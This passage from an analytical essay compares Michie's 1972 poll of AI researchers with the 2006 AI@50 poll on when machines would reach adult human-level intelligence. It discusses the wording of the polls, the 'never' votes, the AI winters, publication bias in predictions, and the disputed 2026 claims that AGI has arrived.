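The AI@50 milestone is probably harder to reach than adult-level intelligence, because an adult can be intelligent without having every ability that any human being has. The milestone also echoes the 1956 conjecture, which Moor (2006), in *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*, quotes as a bold statement of the vision that launched the field. Some people may therefore have voted on whether they still believed in that vision, rather than on when the milestone would be reached.

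The answer options differ even at 50 years, where they seem to match. Someone who expected to wait 60 years might have ticked "50 years" on Michie's form because it was the nearest number, but at Dartmouth could only have chosen "more than 50 years". If five of the twenty people who answered "50 years" in 1972 were rounding down this way, Michie's 26 doubters would become 31, or 49 per cent.

The other votes at AI@50 give some idea of how much the wording mattered. On the question about the architecture of the brain, asked later the same day, 59 of 110 voters (54 per cent) chose "more than 50 years" or "never". Even if the 13 people missing from this second vote had all been doubters, the figure would be only 59 per cent. So changing the question moved the share of doubters by more than 20 points among largely the same people, compared with a gap of 40 points between 1972 and 2006.

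If Michie's question had worked like the one about the brain, the gap between the polls would shrink to 12 points, with an interval from −3 to 28 points, which is consistent with no change. However, answers to the brain question probably understate doubt about the machine. Somebody would still have to build the machine after people understood the brain, so a voter who expected that understanding in 45 years might have expected the machine in 60. On the other hand, a voter might have thought that engineers would succeed without understanding the brain.

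### What to do with the "never" votes

In both polls, 41 per cent of respondents said "more than 50 years". The share who gave 50 years or less fell from 59 per cent in Michie's poll to 19 per cent at AI@50, where another 41 per cent said "never". Michie's published answers have no "never" option.

Leaving out the "never" votes makes the polls more alike. Of the remaining 73 voters, 50, or 68 per cent, chose "more than 50 years". (Dividing the published percentages, 41 by 59, gives 69.) The gap falls from 40 points to 27, with an interval from 11 to 43. A gap of that size is still too large for sampling error alone.

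This correction assumes that people who believed "never" would have skipped Michie's question. They could have answered it instead, and the result depends on how.

| What the 50 "never" voters would have done on Michie's form | Share choosing "more than 50 years" |
|---|---|
| All tick "more than 50 years" | 100 of 123 (81%) |
| Half tick it and half leave the question blank | 75 of 98 (77%) |
| All leave it blank | 50 of 73 (68%) |
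| Half tick it and half choose 50 years or less | 75 of 123 (61%) |
| All choose 50 years or less | 50 of 123 (41%) |

The lower rows would apply if people voted "never" because they took "every aspect" to include consciousness or emotion, but would have given an ordinary date for adult human level. The difference between the polls would disappear completely in the last row, but only if every "never" voter were an optimist about Michie's milestone, which seems very unlikely.

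Four of the 67 people polled are missing from Michie's count, which is a clue to how those who believed "never" responded in 1972. If they all skipped the question, there were at most four of them, or 6 per cent. If more than four took part, the others must have chosen one of the numbers, most naturally "more than 50 years". In that case the "never" votes should stay in the AI@50 result, and the fair comparison is 41 per cent with 81. If hardly any took part, dropping the "never" votes makes the two groups of respondents more alike, but Michie's poll then cannot show how common that opinion was in the field in 1972.

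At the other extreme, everyone who ticked "more than 50 years" in 1972 could have meant "never". If the four blanks also meant "never", that would be 30 of 67, or 45 per cent, slightly more than at AI@50. This is hardly credible, because it would mean that nobody expected success after 2022, but the answers do not exclude it. Outright disbelief could therefore have risen a lot, a little or not at all.

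### Later dates or longer waits?

"More than 50 years" meant after 2022 in Michie's 1972 poll and after 2056 in the 2006 poll at AI@50. Someone who expected the milestone in 2030 all along would have chosen that answer in 1972 but not in 2006. If everyone in the field had kept to the same dates, the share choosing that answer should have fallen.

Of the 63 people who answered Michie's 1972 poll, 17 gave forecasts of 20 years or less, which had expired by 2006 and would have needed revising. Of the other 46, 20 (43 per cent) had answered "50 years", or 2022. If they had kept to that forecast, in 2006 they would have expected the milestone within 16 years. At AI@50 that year, only nine of the 123 voters (7 per cent) chose 25 years or less. Excluding the "never" votes, the share was nine of 73, or 12 per cent.

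This is better evidence of a change than the doubling of doubt, because the gap is wide however one treats the "never" votes. However, the gap is between calendar dates, and a person who always answers "fifty years from now" moves the date back every year without necessarily becoming less confident. The expected wait probably grew too, but that conclusion depends on the problematic comparison of long answers.

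### Did the polls register the AI winters?

The argument that opinion changed starts with the timing of the polls. The 1972 poll came before the AI winters and the 2006 poll after them, and the answers differ in the direction one would expect after two disappointments. In *Implications for AI Research*, a paper on the expert-systems boom, Senator argues that busts affect research funding and trends as well as commercial investment. According to Communications of the ACM, AI grants became harder to get after the boom, which reduced opportunities for graduate students and post-docs. Researchers who stayed in the field may well have advised their own students to avoid grand aims, and some of those students could have been at Dartmouth in 2006.

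But two polls are compatible with almost any course of opinion between them. Confidence could have fallen slowly for 34 years, or collapsed by 1975 and stayed low. It could also have risen during the boom of the 1980s and collapsed afterwards, which would point most clearly to the second winter as the cause. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The disappointment that Lighthill reported came before the British cuts and helped bring them about, so the first winter was partly a result of lost confidence rather than its cause.

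The two polls also surveyed different people. A post-doc who was thirty in 2006 was about eleven when DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle, and can't have lost confidence over it. If opinion changed, it may have been because new people replaced the old, without anyone becoming more doubtful. Michie's sample included British researchers, and the first winter was most severe in Britain. Yet only two of the 32 main speakers in the Dartmouth College programme have British affiliations, Alan Bundy at Edinburgh and Ray Solomonoff in London. The audience may have been more British than the speakers, but the second poll probably contains few people from the laboratories that Lighthill's report hurt.

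Of the ten people at Michie's meeting on Lake Como, only McCarthy is on the AI@50 programme. He is also the only person known to have received Michie's questions and attended AI@50. His forecast had become more definite since 1972, which does not fit the view that researchers lost confidence, though one person's forecast is weak evidence about the field.

The 1972 and 2006 polls did not put the same question to the same people, so they cannot properly measure a change in opinion. Even a survey that does so can be inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues had a panel of researchers who had also answered an earlier survey, and the panel's combined forecast of when there would be an even chance of human-level machines moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, probably because the panel was small, so it may have been due to chance.

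The answer also depends on which later poll is compared with Michie's. Grace notes that the median wait in Michie's poll, 50 years, was longer than in almost all surveys since, which mostly gave 30 to 40. By that comparison, the field became more confident after 1972. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, six or seven years after AI@50, the median year for an even chance of human-level machines was 2040. The medians for their four groups ranged from 2040, for people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, to 2050, for members of the Greek AI association and for the most-cited authors in the field. For a 90 per cent chance, the medians ranged from 2065 to 2093, a spread of 28 years that depended only on who was asked. Opinion may have recovered after 2006, but the Dartmouth audience may also have been unusually doubtful, or its question unusually hard.

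### Money, members and memories

Other records can fill some of the gap between the polls, although none measures the same thing. Funding shows what governments and companies believed, but the evidence is mixed. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, accepted that the *Lighthill Report* and new restrictions on American military money had caused difficulties, but he called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. In South Korea, according to Communications of the ACM, AI funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s, during the American AI winter.

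SIGART's membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, then almost tripled during the supposed first winter. Its parent society, the ACM, grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, according to Communications of the ACM, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. These figures make it hard to believe that people were deserting the field in the 1970s. But membership measures interest, and someone could have joined to learn about expert systems while thinking that machines were centuries away from adult human level. The field could therefore have grown as its members' forecasts lengthened.

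After the second AI winter, the label "AI" became a problem for polls of the field, because many neural network researchers preferred the name "machine learning". They had also had their own conference since 1987. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee and found that few were interested. Any count of people who called themselves AI researchers around 2006 therefore misses some of those whose methods later succeeded. Geoffrey Hinton and Terry Sejnowski spoke at AI@50, but nobody knows how many others like them were in the audience.

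Recollections are the closest evidence of opinion. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974, remembered that the field was in "explosive growth" and that he wondered whether general intelligence could be far off. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder and the simple demonstrations had turned out to be no more than simple demonstrations. Daniel Crevier's history of AI, quoted by Coefficient Giving, describes older researchers in the 1970s gradually realising that their schedule had been "way ahead of reality". Nilsson wrote that the field turned from general problem-solvers to expert programs during the 1970s, partly because general systems were "very hard" to build.

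These accounts agree, and they describe a loss of confidence whose timing cannot be determined from the polls. But they come mostly from the best-known laboratories, which were most affected by the cuts and whose members were the most likely to write memoirs or give interviews. Later events also shape how people remember their past hopes. Statements from the time have their own bias. Powell, in *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, argues that threats to funding influenced what researchers said in 1972 about the consequences of their work. If she is right, changes in their published forecasts could partly reflect changes in what they felt safe saying.

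Forecasts that one person made at different times avoid some of these problems, and Jack Good made several. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted an "explosive development in science", led by machines, for 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. These milestones differ, but between 1959 and 1970 his date moved about fifteen years later. He made this revision before either AI winter, though after other disappointments, including the American government's decision to stop funding machine translation after a critical report in 1966. Grace also reads Michie's poll as a sign that researchers had already become cautious by 1972. If so, much of the loss of confidence that people attribute to the winters happened before the first poll, and comparing 1972 with 2006 would not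 show it.

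## Were AI researchers too optimistic, and how have these forecasts fared?

Popular histories of AI often present its founders as wildly optimistic, usually citing the same few predictions. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found the field, said in a 1957 talk that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In 1967 Minsky was convinced that "within a generation" researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

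### Optimists and doubters before 1972

Coefficient Giving checked many early predictions against the original sources and found that people often exaggerate how extreme some of them were. Simon's 1960 forecast, for example, comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. He expected them to keep an advantage in work that needs flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, and in services that depend on face-to-face contact. Coefficient Giving therefore doubts that he was predicting human-level machines.

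This defence of Simon is weaker than it looks. He was relying on comparative advantage, the economic principle that people do the work where machines have the smallest lead, even if machines are better at everything. If a machine does sums a thousand times faster than a clerk and digs twice as fast as a labourer, people will do the digging. Simon could therefore have believed both that machines would be able to do every job by 1980 and that people would still have jobs.

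The most extreme prediction is also the least reliably reported. In 1970 Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the "general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. Darrach added that other researchers commonly said they needed 15 years, but his article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and claimed that a Stanford robot, which could barely manage a straight corridor, could travel about the moon for months with the right devices.

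Some people in or near the field had doubts from the start. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". Shannon, who helped plan the 1956 workshop, wrote in 1963 that machines clever enough to take over were a long way off, if they ever came. The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that people might work in partnership with computers for 10 years or 500 before machines could think alone, which is close to the range McCarthy gave Michie in 1972.

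Most early publications on AI contain no forecast of how soon it would succeed. Coefficient Giving suggests that the sceptics may have had less reason than Simon and Minsky to write down their opinions.

### Grace's argument

In January 2015 Grace argued that Michie's poll counts against the usual story that AI researchers were too optimistic. Almost three quarters of the answers (46 of 63) were "50 years" or "more than 50 years", so nobody could yet show they were wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection of AI predictions contained only eleven others made before 1980. If those eleven were much more optimistic than the poll, she reasons, they are the outliers. She adds that people who answered recent surveys still gave human-level AI at least a 10 per cent chance by 2022, the year that "50 years" implied. The middle opinion of 1972 therefore did not look absurd four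 decades later.

Grace allows that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days, but she claims that they soon moved to something like modern opinions and did not predict "twenty years" every year from 1956 onwards. Simon and Minsky made their predictions between 1957 and 1967, which fits her claim, since the field could have been overconfident then and cautious by the time Michie polled it.

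Her test of "not yet wrong" suits the question of over-optimism, but it is a poor measure of whether the respondents knew anything, because a forecast of a thousand years would also have passed. The other 17 people, more than a quarter of those who answered, made the same mistake as Simon twelve years after he did.

### Do people who publish predictions differ from people who answer polls?

Published forecasts may be biased toward early dates because someone who expects human-level machines in ten years is more likely to write a book about them, and to find a publisher, than someone who expects them in two centuries. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* develops this explanation, adding that people tend to state beliefs they think others do not share and worry more about events that seem close.

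People who collect predictions can make the bias toward early dates worse. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and the original collection recorded his side of the bet as a prediction but left out his opponent's. Even a careful collector can miss later dates. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will have reason to mention it, so someone who reads all ten books will find only the early dates.

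A poll avoids much of this bias because it also asks the doubters. At AI@50, 100 of the 123 voters chose an answer that gave no date, so a collection of dated predictions would have left them out. But a poll of researchers still shares one bias with books by researchers, since people are more likely to join a field if they think it will succeed.

Published forecasts can distort the record even when researchers say the same thing in public as in private, as McCarthy did when he gave a reporter the same range he had given Michie. The distortion comes from which researchers speak publicly and which of them get printed.

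AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* estimates the effect of publication by comparing seven surveys, all from 2005 or later, with predictions that similar people had published. Three surveys had later medians, by 7, 11 and 23 years, one had a median two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the published predictions. AI Impacts concludes that publication makes the median prediction less than a decade too early. The difference could be larger, because the comparison uses a median of 2056 for AI@50, one of the three surveys within the range, and the true median was later.

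A bias of less than a decade would not fully explain the gap between Michie's poll and the early published predictions. After removing duplicates and doubtful entries, AI Impacts had six predictions from before 1980. All six expected human-level AI in less than 30 years, which was the median for the whole collection. If early and late predictors had been alike, each of the six would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been 1.6 per cent.

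Michie's median was 50 years, more than 20 years longer than any of the six. Even the lowest interpolated estimate, 39 years, is more than nine years longer. So publication bias may have been stronger in the early years, or opinion may have changed before 1972, as Good's did, or both.

### What Armstrong and Sotala counted

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed the original collection of predictions, which two researchers had found by searching the literature. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for a machine with mental abilities comparable to a person's. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the median expert's estimate if a source reported several experts' opinions.

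By that last rule, Michie's 63 answers count as one prediction, which greatly changes the picture of early opinion. Suppose the eleven other predictions from before 1980 were all for 20 years or less. If the poll counts as one prediction of 50 years, 11 of 12 early predictions (92 per cent) were for 20 years or less. If each respondent counts separately, the figure is 28 of 74 (38 per cent).

Neither method is clearly right. Counting the poll once hides the 17 people who expected quick success and the 26 who expected a very long wait, while counting every respondent gives a box ticked in a few seconds the same weight as a forecast argued for in print. AI Impacts later removed the surveys from the collection and treated them separately, which seems the best solution.

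Armstrong and Sotala found that people most commonly predicted AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. This range accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39 per cent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 predictions fell within five years of it.

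Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet, and both Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had thought one column identified experts, but it recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. Its label "expert authority" covered both experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and Brooks all appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups, and Darrach, a journalist from *Life*, was counted as an expert.

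Armstrong then compared the predictors by occupation. He separated other AI researchers from people who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do all the intellectual work that people can.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
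| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but the preference for 10 to 25 years is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists, and much weaker among ordinary AI researchers. In Michie's poll, 17 of the 63 respondents chose 10 or 20 years, which is 27 per cent, the same share as among ordinary AI researchers. The exact match is partly luck, because Michie's form had so few options. It still suggests that his respondents were not very different from AI researchers who published predictions, other than those who had made human-level AI their mission. The long forecasts cannot be compared, because Michie's last option began at 50 years and Armstrong's at 75.

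Sotala had already suggested that how people come to give a forecast matters more than their expertise. Stuart (evidently Armstrong) wrote a post for him comparing the counts from Michie's poll with the rest of the collection, and the poll looked much more pessimistic. Stuart then sorted the published predictions into Michie's options, in case the difference came from how he had grouped the years, but the difference remained.

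Sotala's sorting may have understated the difference. He put a published prediction of 60 years into "more than 50 years", whereas a poll respondent with the same opinion may have rounded down to "50 years". He left out surveys from AGI conferences, whose participants were self-selected by going into AGI. He concluded that there was some support for the view that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than the people whose predictions are widely heard, but he called the poll "a single datapoint".

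### How much can one poll show?

AI@50 looks like a second case of a polled group that was more doubtful than the people who publish, but much of its audience probably came from outside the field. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) lists attendance at that conference as a poor way to choose respondents. Of the surveys he knew, he thought only Müller and Bostrom's poll of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists was free of serious selection problems. Its median forecast, about 37 years ahead, is closer to Michie's than to Simon's twenty years. This slightly supports Grace's view, but the poll was taken forty years after Michie's.

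How Michie found his respondents is unknown, so his poll could be biased in either direction. If they were mostly his friends and fellow enthusiasts, the rest of the field was probably more doubtful, which would strengthen Grace's argument. If many were computer scientists "close to" the field who disliked it, the poll would make AI researchers look more cautious than they were.

The answer "more than 50 years" was also easy to give because it required no theory of how machine intelligence would be developed. Some of the 26 may have ticked it without much thought, as a way of saying they didn't know.

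Muehlhauser suggests instead that people with no idea tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems impossible without a clear path, and anything later seems overconfident unless they can name a specific obstacle. On this theory, the 37 people who chose 10, 20 or 50 years may have been guessing, while the 26 doubters are more likely to have had a reason. The counts cannot show which habit was more common. But if many of the "50 years" answers were guesses of this kind, they deserve little credit for accuracy, whatever happened in 2022.

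### Scoring the two polls

The table shows how the answers stand in late 2026, taking 1972 as the date of Michie's poll.

| Poll | Answer | People | Years implied | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 10 years | 1 | 1982 | Wrong |
| Michie | 20 years | 16 | 1992 | Wrong |
| Michie | 50 years | 20 | About 2022 | Disputed |
| Michie | More than 50 years | 26 | After 2022 | Not wrong |
| AI@50 | Within 10 years | 6 | By 2016 | Wrong, on the usual reading |
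| AI@50 | Between 11 and 25 years | 3 | 2017 to 2031 | Open |
| AI@50 | Between 26 and 50 years | 14 | 2032 to 2056 | Open |
| AI@50 | More than 50 years | 50 | After 2056 | Open |
| AI@50 | Never | 50 | None | Open |

Grace's figure of almost three quarters may now be out of date. If the respondents who answered "50 years" were wrong, the share of answers not yet shown to be mistaken has fallen from 73 per cent to 41 per cent, and a majority of Michie's respondents were too optimistic. If "50 years" was close enough to count as right, the share is still 73 per cent.

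The 26 who chose "more than 50 years" were right whether or not a machine has now reached adult human level. They would be wrong only if one had done so by 2022, and even people who say such a machine exists point to one from 2026, 54 years after the poll. If those people are correct, a respondent who privately expected it to take two centuries was badly wrong, but the poll did not record such estimates.

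Whether the six people at AI@50 who chose "within 10 years" were wrong depends on how they read "the earliest" in the question. They were wrong if they meant that machine intelligence would arrive by 2016, but its absence does not refute them if they meant only that it could. If it arrives before the dates other people chose, that would count against those people on either reading.

The answers "more than 50 years" and "never" are both still unresolved. A machine that met the description before July 2056 would prove both wrong. If the first such machine came after that date, "more than 50 years" would be right and "never" would be wrong. "Never" can't be proved right, because such a machine could always be built later.

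### Has a machine reached adult human level?

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Michie did not define adult human level either, so the dispute over Astra is largely about what his 20 respondents had predicted. The terms have become no clearer since. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as a term from technical papers whose meaning "has slipped".

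The best evidence for Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a program must work out the goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions and plan how to reach it. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test requires several of the seven abilities that Michie listed in 1973, including building an internal model of the surroundings and using it to plan.

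Another AI model contributed to a famous result in mathematics in November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Specialists in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs step by step, certified the formal proof a day after he released it. Alpöge said that Claude had often "outpaced" him.

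Almost no adult could have done this, with or without help. But Heuristic DENDRAL already outperformed trained chemists at one task when Michie wrote, so beating experts in a single subject was never enough to settle the question.

Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, argued the opposite after Elon Musk welcomed the proof as the arrival of superintelligence. In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), he objects that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users replied that the 17-year-old had been learning for 17 years and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

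LeCun's objection resembles Michie's comparison between flying to the moon and going down to the tobacconist. If adult human level includes running an ordinary errand in person, no machine had reached it by late 2026, but Brockman has a serious case if it means only the reasoning someone can do at a keyboard.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has taken a position between the two. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, whereas in December 2025 he said it was five to ten years away. He considers continuous learning one of the things still missing, since models do not automatically update what they know after a new experience. Michie's list ended with a similar requirement, that a program should revise its picture of the world in light of past failures and successes.

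On a strict reading, the 20 people who answered "50 years" were wrong, because nobody in this dispute claims that a machine reached the milestone by 2022. If they chose "50 years" only as the nearest number on the form, they may have been close. They would be off by four years on Brockman's date and six or seven on Hassabis's, while the people who answered "20 years" would be off by more than thirty. If LeCun is right about how much is missing, the error of the "50 years" group is still growing.

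Other forecasts made in 2026 have also moved earlier. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the group behind the AI Futures Model, reports that the group's dates became slightly earlier. Its main milestone is narrower, a system so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

All of these are published statements, which tend to predict early dates. Hassabis acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. Researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues in 2019 gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2060, 88 years after Michie's poll, but they answered before any of the systems now in dispute existed.

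If Hassabis is right and his milestone is close enough to the one at AI@50, only three of the 123 voters there will have chosen the correct range. Another 114 will have been too pessimistic, a larger share than that of Michie's respondents who were too optimistic, even on the harshest count.
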